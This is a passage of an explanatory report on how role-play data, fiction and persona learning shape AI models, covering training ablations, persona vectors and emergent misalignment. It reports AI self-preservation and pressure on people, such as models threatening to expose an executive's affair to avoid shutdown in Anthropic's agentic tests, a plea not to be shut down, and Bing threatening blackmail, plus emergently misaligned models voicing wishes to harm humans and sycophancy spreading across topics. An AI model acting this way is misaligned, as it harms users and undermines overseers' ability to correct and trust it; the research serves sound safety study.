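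Role-play data can draw on real people's lives even when no user donates a private chat. *PersonaArena* (Shi, Lian and colleagues, 2026) started from a public collection of 681,000 blog posts by about 19,000 people. A language model replaced names and addresses with invented ones and inferred each writer's job, personality, values and experiences. Other models used the resulting 1,000 profiles to act out social scenes, and a panel of models scored the performances. Shi and colleagues then used high-quality scenes as fine-tuning data. The bloggers had made their posts public, but probably few of them expected the posts to be used to create characters.

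Existing scripts are another source of dialogue. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes extracting about 80,000 dialogues for more than a thousand characters from public scripts, transcripts and character profiles for a small role-play model. A separate model trained to judge role-play then filtered the dialogues. Film lines written by people should sound less like a chatbot, but film characters talk to other characters and never to a user who might want to stop.

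Dialogue written by a model carries over that model's habits, including its stock phrases and the things it avoids. If the model steers every argument towards reconciliation, the fine-tuning data will contain few characters who hold a grudge. But a developer can choose the scenes, and could ask for several hundred in which the user steps out of the story and the character respects that, which may be very rare in human logs.

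### How much role-play people actually do

Published estimates of how often people use models for role-play range from under 1% to more than half. OpenRouter is a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Its *State of AI* (2025) analysed 100 trillion tokens and found that role-play made up more than half of the traffic to open-weight models, which anyone can download. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) put games and role-play at 0.4% of messages. In a 2025 study of emotional conversations with Claude, Anthropic put companionship and role-play together at under 0.5% of conversations.

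Some of this gap comes from counting different things. A chat model usually rereads the whole conversation before each reply, so long scenes use up tokens very quickly. Suppose each exchange, a message and its reply, adds 300 tokens. PIPPA's average conversation has about 20 exchanges, so by the end the model has processed

300 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 63,000 tokens

If a role-play scene takes 63,000 tokens and a single question and answer takes 300, Anthropic's method would count each as one conversation, while OpenRouter's would give the scene 210 times the weight of the question.

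Users also seek out models that comply with their requests. The conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M come from a free site that offered many models. Vicuna-33B, an open model with little safety training, and Llama-2-13B-chat, which Meta had trained to refuse, each had about 30,000 conversations. The moderation tool flagged user messages in 23% of the Vicuna conversations and 3% of the Llama ones. Vicuna produced flagged sexual replies in 6,279 conversations, and Llama in 18. A few persistent users may account for much of the difference, but they too had evidently found out which model would comply. Open-weight models also appeal to such users because they can fine-tune them or run them without a company's filter.

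The mainstream figures may be too low. Gupta and colleagues point out that recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention erotic content, although there is plenty of evidence that people seek it from chatbots. They suspect the companies have folded it into a broader category such as content creation. That's plausible, and it would hide some sexual role-play, but probably not a share anywhere near as large as OpenRouter's.

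### Companies' own conversations

Even a tiny share of a mainstream assistant's traffic is a lot of text. OpenAI reported about 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in mid-2025. If 0.4% of those were games and role-play, that would be roughly ten million messages a day, or ten times as many as in all of PIPPA.

Company policies generally allow training on such chats. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, though users could often opt out. Anthropic had generally left consumer chats out of training until the autumn of 2025, when it asked users to choose, with the setting already switched to allow training. Business customers usually get stricter terms.

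A company that has permission to train on chats might not fine-tune on the role-play among them. It could filter out sexual conversations, use only the prompts, or use the chats to decide what to improve and then write new examples. The passages on role-play in the DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GLM-5 reports don't mention users' conversations as a source.

The same caution applies to companion products. King and colleagues found that four of the six companies appeared to combine chats with data from their other products. Meta, for instance, has offered AI characters on Instagram and also builds general-purpose models, so chats with those characters could in principle help train a general assistant. This is an inference from Meta's ownership of both products, and no documented case supports it. A separate companion company would have to sell or license its logs before another company could train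 an assistant on them, unless users copied out and shared their own chats, as PIPPA's donors did.

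## What models gain and lose when fiction is added to training

A language model trained partly on novels gets much better at predicting other novels and only slightly worse at predicting encyclopedia articles. Its gains mostly concern dialogue and the people speaking. It is less clear whether fiction helps a model on standard tests. Post-training later makes the model's own stories far more alike. Nearly all of this evidence comes from novels and short stories. One experiment removed fan fiction from an assistant's training data, but only a small amount and only at a late stage.

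### Training with and without fiction

Researchers can find out what fiction teaches by comparing two models that differ only in whether their training data included fiction, a method called data ablation. Developers often run ablations on small models before choosing the data for a large one. The ablations for *Dolma* (2024), an open corpus of three trillion tokens, used a model with 1.2 billion parameters.

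In practice, it's hard to isolate the effect of adding fiction. If the fiction is added on top of the other text, the model that gets it trains for longer. If the total stays the same, the fiction replaces some of the other text.

Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, trained two copies of BERT, Google's 2018 model, on 2 billion words each. The first copy's training data came entirely from Wikipedia. The second's combined 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia with 500 million words of novels from Smashwords, the self-publishing site that supplied BookCorpus. BERT fills in a hidden word using the text on both sides, rather than writing from left to right as a chatbot does, so Roland and So tested both copies by hiding words in passages that were in neither copy's training data.

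Adding novels to the training data slightly lowered accuracy at predicting a hidden word in Wikipedia text, from 65% for the copy trained without novels to 63% for the copy trained with them. On unseen novels, it raised accuracy from 54% to 66%.

Accuracy only counts a model's first guess. Roland and So also compared the copies on loss, the penalty that training is designed to reduce, which is lower when a model gives the right word a higher probability. They measured loss in bits, so lowering it by one bit doubles the probability of the right word. On unseen novels, training on fiction lowered the loss by 1.03 bits per word, and the typical probability of the right word (a geometric average) rose from about 9% to about 19%. On Wikipedia, the same training raised the loss by about 0.23 bits per word, and the typical probability fell from about 18% to 15%.

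### What the novels taught

Even on Wikipedia, the copy with novels did consistently better on a couple of dozen words. They included pronouns such as "you", "she" and "them", modal verbs such as "could" and "would", and the verbs "know" and "want". The list also included "eyes", "asks", "something" and "really", and a few oddities such as "scorer" and the pound sign. The copy with novels did especially badly on proper names, including "Michelle" and "Ronnie".

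This makes sense if novels mainly teach a model to follow people through a scene. The model has to keep track of who is present to choose between "he" and "she", but filling in "Ronnie" in an article about a footballer is easier after training on more articles about footballers.

Roland and So then had both copies generate sentences. The Wikipedia copy wrote about election dates, chart positions and a bird that builds a dummy nest. About half of the other copy's sentences included dialogue, such as "our man died. he was accounted for." Another quarter described what characters did or thought.

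They also looked for the passages in unseen novels that fiction training had made most predictable, taking the top one from each of fifty authors. Every passage had several characters talking, thinking about each other or touching, and nearly all came at a turning point in the story. In one, a woman in a hospital bed sees a man clench his jaw and realizes he wants to argue. But popular novels are full of such scenes, so fifty passages picked at random might look similar.

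The 1.03 bits probably overstate what fiction adds to a current model. The copy without novels was trained only on an encyclopedia, which contains very little conversation. A current model without fiction would still learn from forums, interviews and film scripts. Novels also made up a quarter of the data here, while fan fiction is probably no more than one or two percent of the data in a large training run.

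Effects that appear in larger models also may not show up in small ones. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) tested models on data from a different year than their pretraining data. The mismatch clearly hurt models with 1.5 billion parameters but had no significant effect on models with 20 million. BERT, with about 110 million, is closer in size to the smaller models, so its results are better evidence of which skills fiction teaches than of how much a current model gains from it.

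### The Norwegian study

Norway's government wanted to know how much language models gain from copyrighted books and newspapers, to help it decide how to pay their authors. De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, first trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 40 billion words of mostly Norwegian text that excluded these works. They then trained copies of the model for 10,000 more steps, giving each copy a different selection of the excluded works. One copy got only fiction, from 117,319 books.

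They tested the models on 28 tasks, grouped into nine skills. Fiction lowered the total score by 1.40%, while nonfiction books raised it by about 3% and newspapers by 6.37%. The detailed scores, each out of 100, are more mixed:

| Skill | Before | After fiction | After nonfiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 69.5 | 74.2 | 76.3 |
| Fairness and truthfulness | 53.5 | 48.0 | 56.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 38.0 | 33.7 | 31.8 |
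| World knowledge | 41.1 | 39.7 | 41.1 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 39.9 | 41.4 | 40.7 |
| Norwegian language | 38.3 | 41.2 | 52.5 |
| Summarization | 32.5 | 28.4 | 29.5 |
| Translation | 41.6 | 37.3 | 38.9 |
| Variation and readability | 59.7 | 64.3 | 60.1 |

Training on fiction improved four skills and lowered five, but some of the losses probably have little to do with fiction. Reading comprehension and summarization fell after training on each of the nine selections, including newspapers. Further training on any narrow kind of text might have caused the same declines. De la Rosa and colleagues can't rule this out because they didn't train a copy of the model for 10,000 further steps on the original mixture.

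Newspapers lowered the fairness and truthfulness score by almost exactly as much as novels did, although the drop looks more like something novels would cause, since their characters lie and repeat popular myths.

The fiction copy also trained on each of its books more than twice as often as the nonfiction copy did. Every copy trained for the same number of steps, but the fiction collection was less than half the size of the nonfiction one.

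The tests could hardly have detected what Roland and So found, because none of the nine skills involves writing dialogue, following a plot or keeping a character consistent. The closest is variation and readability, where fiction gave the largest gain of any selection, 7.83%. That score combines how rarely a model repeats words with how long its sentences and words are, so some of the gain may only reflect shorter sentences learned from novels. De la Rosa and colleagues call for new tests of creative writing and plot understanding. Until such tests exist, the 1.40% is a reason not to expect novels to improve a model's summaries, but it provides very little evidence about role-play.

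Other results from the same study suggest that a model already trained on a lot of text gains less from more books. Adding all the protected books and newspapers, along with some extra web text, raised the score of a model trained from scratch by 6.73%. The same addition raised the score of a model built from Mistral 7B, which was trained mainly on English, by only about 0.6%.

### Removing books from the Pile

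An earlier ablation seems to point the other way. Longpre and colleagues divided the Pile, an open corpus whose makers had left out fan fiction, into nine kinds of text. They trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters on the full corpus and nine more on versions that each left out one kind, then tested them all on 27 sets of questions. Books made up only about 7% of the data, but removing them lowered the average score by 2.7%. Removing a similar amount of web text linked from Reddit lowered it by 1.4%. Only removing Common Crawl, which made up more than a quarter of the data, lowered the score more than removing books.

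Removing books from the training data lowered scores most on commonsense questions, by 6.5%. Oddly, it raised scores by 1% on questions about books. In the Norwegian study, adding fiction also improved commonsense reasoning slightly.

These results don't necessarily contradict the Norwegian ones, in which nonfiction raised the total score and fiction lowered it. The Pile's books include both novels and nonfiction, and Longpre and colleagues removed them together, so the benefit of the books could have come largely from the nonfiction.

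### How post-training narrows a model's fiction

A base model trained on a lot of fiction can write in many styles, but post-training takes away much of that range. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) showed this with four versions of one model, Olmo 32B. The first was the base model, and each later version added one stage of training, first on example replies, then on pairs of replies with the better one marked, and finally with reinforcement learning. Each version continued the same human-written stories, including 3,023 from *The New Yorker*, from several points in the text.

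The base model was more melodramatic than the human writers. A classifier labelled about 47% of the model's sentences as conflict, compared with 20% in the original *New Yorker* endings. Li and colleagues suspect that highly emotional genres are over-represented on the web. Fan fiction could well be one of these genres, though they didn't test this.

Post-training then overcorrected. In the final version, conflict fell to 7.5% and neutral sentences rose from 13% to 45%, compared with 29% in the originals. Warmth and sadness changed much less. The stories also became more alike in style. The base model's stories varied about six times as much as the human ones, while the final version's varied only about half as much as the human ones.

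Li and colleagues found less emotional intensity after post-training in three other model families too. They didn't ask readers whether the stories felt flat, and they can't tell which data or rewards caused the change.

The narrowing is easy to see when a user simply asks for a story. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. At least one of eleven words, including "lighthouse", "keeper" and "Elias", appeared in 88.3% of the stories, and "lighthouse" alone appeared in more than half. The name "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent as in contemporary novels.

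Olmo 3's post-training data is public, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source. They found 78,958 stories, about three-quarters derived from WildChat, the public log of ChatGPT conversations. Many were fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, and some were sexual. Fewer than 4% of all the stories contained any of the eleven words. The share was 3% in the example replies, 8% in the preferred replies and nearly 11% in the reinforcement learning data, so the later stages may have had an outsized influence. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult material.

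We can't judge what a model learned from fan fiction by its default stories. Olmo 3's post-training data contained far more fan fiction than lighthouse stories, but the model still writes about lighthouses. "Write a story" is also a very open request. A user who names a fandom and two characters may get a story much closer to fan fiction, but Hamilton and Mimno didn't test that in the main experiment.

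Training on more fiction might restore some of the variety in models' stories. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, trained the base versions of two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, on 18 million tokens of novels and stories. To make the models follow instructions, they then added 60% of the difference in weights between each original base model and its instruction-tuned version. The stories became more varied in genre, tone and style, but the share of Llama's stories that came to a proper end fell from 73% to 11%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded both variety and quality then raised that share to 98.5% and made the stories more varied still.

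It isn't clear how much the novels contributed. The stories became less varied when Solati Dehkordi and Lampos added back more of the instruction tuning, so leaving out 40% of it probably explains part of the gain. Testing a model with the same 60% of the instruction tuning and no novels would show how large that part is.

### Fan fiction in a modern assistant

Among these studies, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) came closest to removing fan fiction from an assistant, in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They examined Dolci, the open post-training data for Olmo 3, and found that some of its preferred replies would teach a model to write fan fiction on objectionable themes. Training Llama-3.1-8B on these preferences made it write more of this fiction, as rated by GPT-5.5 on a seven-point scale. They then filtered out the examples by searching for telltale patterns in the text and trained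 again. The rating fell slightly, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

One likely reason is that the model had already learned to write such stories. Bhalla and colleagues found a much larger group of similar examples in the data for the earlier fine-tuning stage, which they had left unchanged. Removing a small amount of text late in training can't undo that earlier learning. They also removed only the objectionable fan fiction and measured only whether the model wrote more like it, so the experiment doesn't show what fan fiction in general does to an assistant.

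None of these studies adds or removes interactive fiction or companion logs, and none measures how fiction of any kind affects role-play, refusals or manipulation. The novels in Roland and So's experiment are a reasonable substitute for fan fiction, since they are largely amateur romance and fantasy. They probably teach much the same things about dialogue and following characters through a scene. But a novel usually gives one version of its characters, while fan fiction, as Gupta and colleagues point out, keeps rearranging the same ones. A model trained on thousands of versions of Sherlock Holmes may learn something about keeping a character consistent that it couldn't learn from thousands of unrelated heroes.

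Novels are a limited substitute for interactive fiction as training data, because their readers can't type "take key" and change what happens. They are even more limited as a substitute for companion chat, where the model is talking with a real person.

A direct test needn't take much compute. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes ten experiments run within a single pretraining run, which together changed only 1.8% of the data. In one, researchers added texts about invented people and things, then asked the model about them. Researchers could likewise add role-play set in an invented world and test how well the model plays its characters. This method works for skills the model could only have learned from the added text. A habit such as refusing requests or clinging to the user could come from anywhere in the data, so testing for fiction's effect on it would still require training two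 separate models.

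## How fictional characters become personas a model can adopt

A model that predicts fiction has to work out which character is speaking. According to one influential account, an assistant gets its personality the same way, with the model inferring from the text so far who is probably speaking and continuing as that speaker would. Several experiments fit this account, and researchers can now find and adjust traits such as malice inside a model, but they know much less about which texts the traits came from. Most of the experiments used questionnaires, requests for advice or short invented scenes, and only a few involved published fiction.

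### Working out who is speaking

Suppose a model has a list of personas that might be speaking. The probability of the next token is then a sum over all of them:

p(next token | text) = Σ p(next token | persona, text) × p(persona | text)

Each persona's prediction counts in proportion to how probable that persona is, given the text so far.

Take a model that starts with a 2% probability that a romantic companion is answering, and 98% for all the alternatives together. The user writes a line of stage direction, "I sink onto the sofa beside you." Suppose this line is 100 times likelier in a conversation with a companion than in the alternatives. By Bayes' rule, which reweights each possibility by how well it predicted the new evidence, the companion's probability becomes

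(0.02 × 100) ÷ (0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 1) = 67%

This also changes the probability of the next word. If a companion would say "darling" next 5% of the time, and the alternatives 0.01% of the time, raising the companion's probability from 2% to 67% raises the word's probability from about 0.11% to 3.4%. If the model writes "darling", the word becomes part of the text and counts as further evidence. A companion is 500 times more likely to say it than the alternatives are, so the companion's probability rises from 67% to 99.9%. This would help explain why a persona tends to persist once the model has started writing in its voice.

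Assistant training makes such shifts harder by raising the starting probability of the assistant and lowering that of every other character. If the companion starts at 0.1% instead of 2%, the same stage direction raises it only to 9%. But a second, equally telling line would raise it to 91%, so a long role-play can still overcome the training.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested this kind of arithmetic on a small assistant, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They showed it up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered yes-or-no questions as, for example, a psychopath would, and then asked it a new question. As the examples accumulated, the model's answers changed slowly, then suddenly, then levelled off, in the same S-shaped curve that Bayes' rule produces. The researchers' formula predicted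 the model's probabilities on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98. To get this fit, they had to let the evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples, whereas the companion calculation counts every line in full.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) reports signs that a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, also favors the assistant persona at first. The model played a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant, and answered a question about looking at the stars in each role. G. then measured the surprisal of each answer, meaning how improbable its tokens were to the model, under instructions describing the model as a helpful assistant. Over the first 20 tokens, average surprisal was two to three times as high under these instructions as under the matching role's instructions, and the gap had narrowed by token 80. We would expect this if the model began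 by assuming that the assistant was speaking and then revised that assumption.

G. calls this interpretation speculative, and simple Bayesian updating doesn't explain everything in the study. When the model played a vivid character, such as a dragon, and had to judge whether it had written a passage, it seemed to compare the passage with what the assistant would have written. If the simplest version of the theory were right, the model would have compared the passage with what the real author would have written.

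### From role-play to persona selection

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposed thinking of a chatbot as playing a part. The developer puts a short description and some sample dialogue before the conversation, and the model continues as a character who fits them. As the conversation grows, it can outweigh the description, so users may move the model into a different part without meaning to.

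Some researchers argue that language models learn many of their personas from stories. Love triangles are common in fiction, for example, so a chatbot given the right prompt will play the rejected lover. The researchers had in mind Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which professed love for a user and threatened blackmail in February 2023.

Shanahan and colleagues argue that a model keeps many possible characters open and narrows them down as it goes, whereas an actor usually learns one part in advance. They take this idea from a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. They compare it to a game of twenty questions in which the model has supposedly thought of an object. If the user gives up and regenerates the answer several times, the model may name different objects, all consistent with its earlier replies. Similarly, a companion character whose description doesn't mention a home town might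 come from Leeds in one reply and from Lisbon when the user regenerates it. On this view, there is no true self behind the characters.

The persona selection model that Marks and colleagues published in 2026 keeps this picture of pretraining and adds an account of post-training. After pretraining, many versions of the Assistant are possible, some helpful and some rude or manipulative. Each post-training example is evidence about which version is right. For example, a patient reply to a confused user makes versions that would have replied patiently more probable. Marks and colleagues stress that training leaves a range of Assistants rather than a single one, so the conversation can still affect which one responds.

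Marks and colleagues apply this idea to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly much more widely. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, and it began to express a desire to harm humans or take over the world. Marks and colleagues argue that someone who slips security holes into other people's code is more likely to be malicious, so the training made a malicious Assistant more probable.

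Training on insecure code does much less damage if the user in the examples explicitly asks for insecure code. Writing it is then only evidence of following instructions. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to bully. A villain's lines in a story might therefore be weaker evidence about the Assistant than the same lines in an ordinary reply, although this finding comes from code, not fiction.

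### Objections to treating the assistant as a character

The formula is less informative than it looks, because we can describe any text predictor as a weighted sum of speakers in many different ways. The account has content only if it makes predictions that could be wrong, or if models contain something that corresponds to personas.

A commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues objected that emergent misalignment wasn't a prediction of this kind. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, the commenter argued, so Marks and colleagues could also have counted it as a success if the model had stayed harmless. The reply was that much of the training code looked deliberately harmful. In about a sixth of the examples, for instance, the code opened a file to every user of the computer although nobody had asked for that.

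The objection is fair for insecure code but weaker for other experiments. A model trained to use archaic bird names began answering other questions as though it were the 19th century, claiming for instance that the United States had 38 states. The commenter conceded that this result was harder to explain away.

Other objections concern reinforcement learning. One commenter argued that enough of it starts to break down the distinction between the Assistant and the underlying model. Another suggested that OpenAI's GPT-4o kept users engaged in some ways that had probably never appeared in its pretraining text.

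Marks and colleagues take seriously the possibility that something other than the personas drives a model's behavior. If a developer rewards a model for keeping users engaged, the model might learn a simple mechanism that switches between personas until one holds the user's attention. Each persona could be sincere, and none would need to want engagement, so someone who studied only the personas would miss the cause. The views they describe range from one in which the model has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask to one in which it is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals.

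The evidence is mixed on whether a model contains a hidden agent with constant goals. When Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a programming file, much as a base model might, which makes such an agent less plausible. But in another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message about a coin toss that would decide between a probability puzzle and a program for poisoning a city's water. It wrote "heads", which meant the puzzle, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, its base model usually gave each side about half the probability. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text that was supposed to be the user's.

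The model's habits can also carry over into a fictional role. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) turned books and scripts into simulated worlds and had models play the characters from a chosen point in the story. At each decision, they compared the character's action with what the model did without the persona. In three out of four choices, the model's default was already something the character might do. Where the two differed, the model was more cautious than the character. Interviews inside the story confirmed that the persona was still present.

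The result looks more like an assistant playing a character than a model becoming one, since the assistant's default caution limits how far the part can go. This is compatible with persona selection, but it makes the Assistant more than one character among many. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes the Assistant as a privileged persona, with values and traits designed to stay stable.

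### Persona vectors in Olmo 3

Researchers look for something like personas in a model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next as the model processes text. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes directions in these numbers, called persona vectors, that each control one character trait, such as evil or sycophancy. When the activations move further in one of these directions, the model shows more of that trait.

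Moving along such a direction can change one trait, but it doesn't identify a whole character. The philosophy paper *This Is So Claude!* (2026) points out that being able to control sycophancy doesn't establish the boundaries of a single mind.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, investigated when these directions appear. They examined four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor) in 17 of the copies of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 that its developers saved during pretraining and released.

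Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers wrote about a character called Alex. One description might present him as someone who "operates with intent to cause harm", and another as harmless. They asked what Alex would do if he found a neighbor's lost wallet. In an evil continuation, he might keep the cash and return the empty wallet.

A second model scored the continuations, and the researchers kept only those that were coherent and clearly showed the intended trait. They averaged the activations over each group and subtracted:

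persona vector = average for evil continuations − average for harmless continuations

To steer a model, they added a multiple of this vector to its activations while it wrote. In other words,

new activations = old activations + c × typical size of activations × direction of the vector

The number c sets the strength. Activations differ a lot in size between early and late copies of the model, so scaling by the typical size makes the same value of c comparable across them. The researchers then scored how much more of the trait the model showed on 20 new neutral prompts.

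Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may exist earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherent text. The evil vector had reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while the humor vector still barely worked at the end of pretraining. The vectors also kept changing direction. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Even so, early vectors worked on the finished assistant.

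Post-training therefore seems to adjust existing traits rather than build them from scratch. Fine-tuning on example replies weakened only the impoliteness vector, probably because the examples were polite. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse replies, then weakened the evil and sycophancy vectors. Reinforcement learning came last and reduced them only slightly more, and none of the stages erased the vectors.

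Moskvoretskii and colleagues found broadly similar results in another open model, Apertus-8B, whose earliest available checkpoint was already 1.4% of the way through pretraining. But most of the evil vectors extracted from its pretraining checkpoints had almost no effect on the finished assistant. How much of a harmful trait survives post-training may therefore depend on the model.

The researchers extracted evil vectors from short narrated scenes and from dialogues, as well as from descriptions of what Alex would do. A vector from narrated scenes raised evil scores in dialogues by 25.5 points out of 100, compared with 18.8 for a vector from dialogues. Scores varied widely between answers, so the difference may not mean much. But the evil direction in a story clearly overlaps with the one in a conversation, and a model could hardly carry a trait from fan fiction to chat without such overlap.

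Moskvoretskii and colleagues don't identify which training texts produced the vectors, leaving that for later work. They suggest that evil develops early because it is simple and common online. By 12 billion tokens, a model whose data was 1% fan fiction would have trained on about 120 million tokens of it. It would also have trained on many insults, news reports and arguments, any of which could have taught it about cruelty. Repeating the experiment on two models, one trained without fiction, would help separate these sources.

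### Tracing traits back to fiction

In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used influence functions to try to trace individual outputs back to training passages. These functions estimate how the probability of an output would change if a passage appeared one more time in the training data. One output was an AI assistant's plea not to be shut down. For a model with 52 billion parameters, many of the most influential passages were science fiction about machines with humanlike feelings or a wish to survive. For a much smaller model, the top passages mainly shared phrases with the plea. The larger model seemed to have learned something from the stories' themes as well as their wording.

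These estimates are approximate, and the researchers studied pretrained models before any assistant training. Their example also concerns stories about AI, which later researchers have deliberately added to training. It is weaker evidence of what a model learns from stories about human lovers and villains.

In 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a possible link between emergent misalignment and villains, as Marks and colleagues describe. They studied emergently misaligned versions of GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many narrower features, each active on a particular kind of text. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", controlled the misalignment more strongly than any other. The model behaved worse when they strengthened this feature and better when they suppressed it.

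In pretraining documents, the same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters. This suggests that training on a narrow kind of bad behavior had strengthened a type of character the model had already learned. But the quotations may not have created the feature, which might have formed from real people's abusive forum posts and then also responded to fictional villains. Testing this would require removing the quotations from pretraining and checking whether the feature still appeared.

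An experiment based on the *Terminator* films gives evidence that knowledge of a fictional character can change how a model acts. According to Marks and colleagues, Betley's team trained a model to respond like the good Terminator of the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it behaved like the evil Terminator of that film. The fine-tuning had taught it only the good version, so it must have taken the evil one from what it already knew about the films. That knowledge could have come from fan fiction, but also from reviews, scripts or encyclopedia plot summaries.

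### Drift away from the Assistant

A model can also leave its default persona without further training. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Christina Lu and colleagues measured the directions of many personas in models' activations and found the main line along which the personas differ. Marks and colleagues report that the Assistant sits at one extreme of this line, close to helpful, professional human characters. Pushing a model towards the other end seemed to make it stop identifying as an AI.

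The axis already exists in the base models, where it appears to represent human characters who resemble an assistant. Post-training seems to have placed the model at one end of a range learned in pretraining. This is consistent with the idea that the Assistant starts with a high probability, and with the Olmo 3 results.

Some conversations, including emotional ones, moved the models away from that end, and they behaved less like assistants. Companion chat is often emotional, so a user who confides in a general assistant every night might gradually move it towards another persona, even if its developer never fine-tuned it on companion logs. Training data may therefore only partly explain why an assistant starts to sound like a companion.

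Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent drift by limiting how far the activations could move along the axis. The share of harmful responses fell from 83% to 41% in Qwen3 32B and from 65% to 33% in Llama 3.3 70B. The models' scores on mathematics, general knowledge and emotional intelligence stayed about the same or improved slightly. Models held near the Assistant still complied with some requests they should have refused.

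### Predicting how far a persona spreads

Emergent misalignment matters to anyone who fine-tunes a model on a narrow set of role-plays, because a model that learns to flatter or endanger people in one setting may also do so elsewhere. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much this happens. Their training data was bad or flattering advice and included no fiction or companion chat.

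Researchers fine-tuned five assistants with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. Some runs used harmful advice about medicine or extreme sports to teach an unsafe persona. Others used answers to legal or medical questions to teach a sycophantic persona. The researchers then asked the models about subjects not in the fine-tuning data, such as cooking, home repairs and money, and another model judged how often the replies showed the persona.

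The rate on the training subject predicted the rate on each new subject. The relationship was close to a straight line once the researchers had applied a probit transform, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For instance, 50% is at the center and 84% is one standard deviation above it. In symbols, with Φ⁻¹ for the transform,

Φ⁻¹(rate on new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on training subject)

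Here α sets the height of the line and β is its slope, which measures how readily the persona spreads. Suppose the slope is 0.5 and a model gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions and 30% of home-repair questions. If further training raises the medical rate to 84%, one standard deviation higher, the home-repair rate should rise by half a standard deviation, to about 49%.

For each pair of subjects, models from different families fell close to the same line. Changing the learning rate or training longer mostly moved a model along that line. Using these settings to limit the spread would therefore also weaken what the model learned about the training subject.

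One exception was Olmo 3, which had a slope of only 0.16 when the researchers trained models on extreme sports and tested them on medicine, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the others. They also left out one model at a time and predicted its results from the rest. The predictions explained a median of 94% of the variation for sycophancy but only 67% for unsafe advice. A developer with a new model could roughly forecast how far unsafe behavior would spread, but would still need to test the model.

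Training only some of the layers changed the slope for unsafe advice. Mukherjee and colleagues compared updating a model's first three layers with updating its last three. When they trained on medical advice and tested on home-repair questions, the slope was 0.63 with the early layers and 0.37 with the late ones. The late layers could still learn the behavior well on the training subject, but less of it spread to other subjects.

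This method didn't confine sycophancy to one topic. Models that had learned to flatter people about legal questions also flattered them about money, security and sport at nearly the same rate, whether the researchers trained the early or the late layers.

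## How stories about AI affect the way assistants act

Training a language model on stories about well-behaved AIs can make it behave better, at least in tests. Anthropic found this while trying to stop its Claude models from blackmailing people in invented scenarios. The company also believes that Claude originally learned to blackmail people from text about evil AIs, but nobody has tested this by removing such text and training Claude again. In most of the experiments, other models wrote the stories and articles about AI used for training. Fan fiction and romance are mainly about people, and the best evidence on stories about people comes from one study of short, artificial ones.

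### The blackmail test

In 2025, Anthropic tested sixteen leading models as agents, which take actions on their own instead of only answering questions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the best-known scenario, in which the model monitors email for an invented company called Summit Bridge. It reads emails showing that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is about to shut it down and is having an affair.

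Researchers gave several models a goal, a threat to that goal, and knowledge of an affair they could use against the person responsible for the threat. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Because the researchers set up these conditions, the rates don't predict how often models would do this in ordinary use. Anthropic says it hasn't seen this behavior in deployment.

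### Why Anthropic suspects a gap in training

A year later, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for the blackmail:

- The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally encouraged it.
- It was a side effect of other training, such as training for new capabilities.
- Safety training hadn't covered situations like this one, so Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

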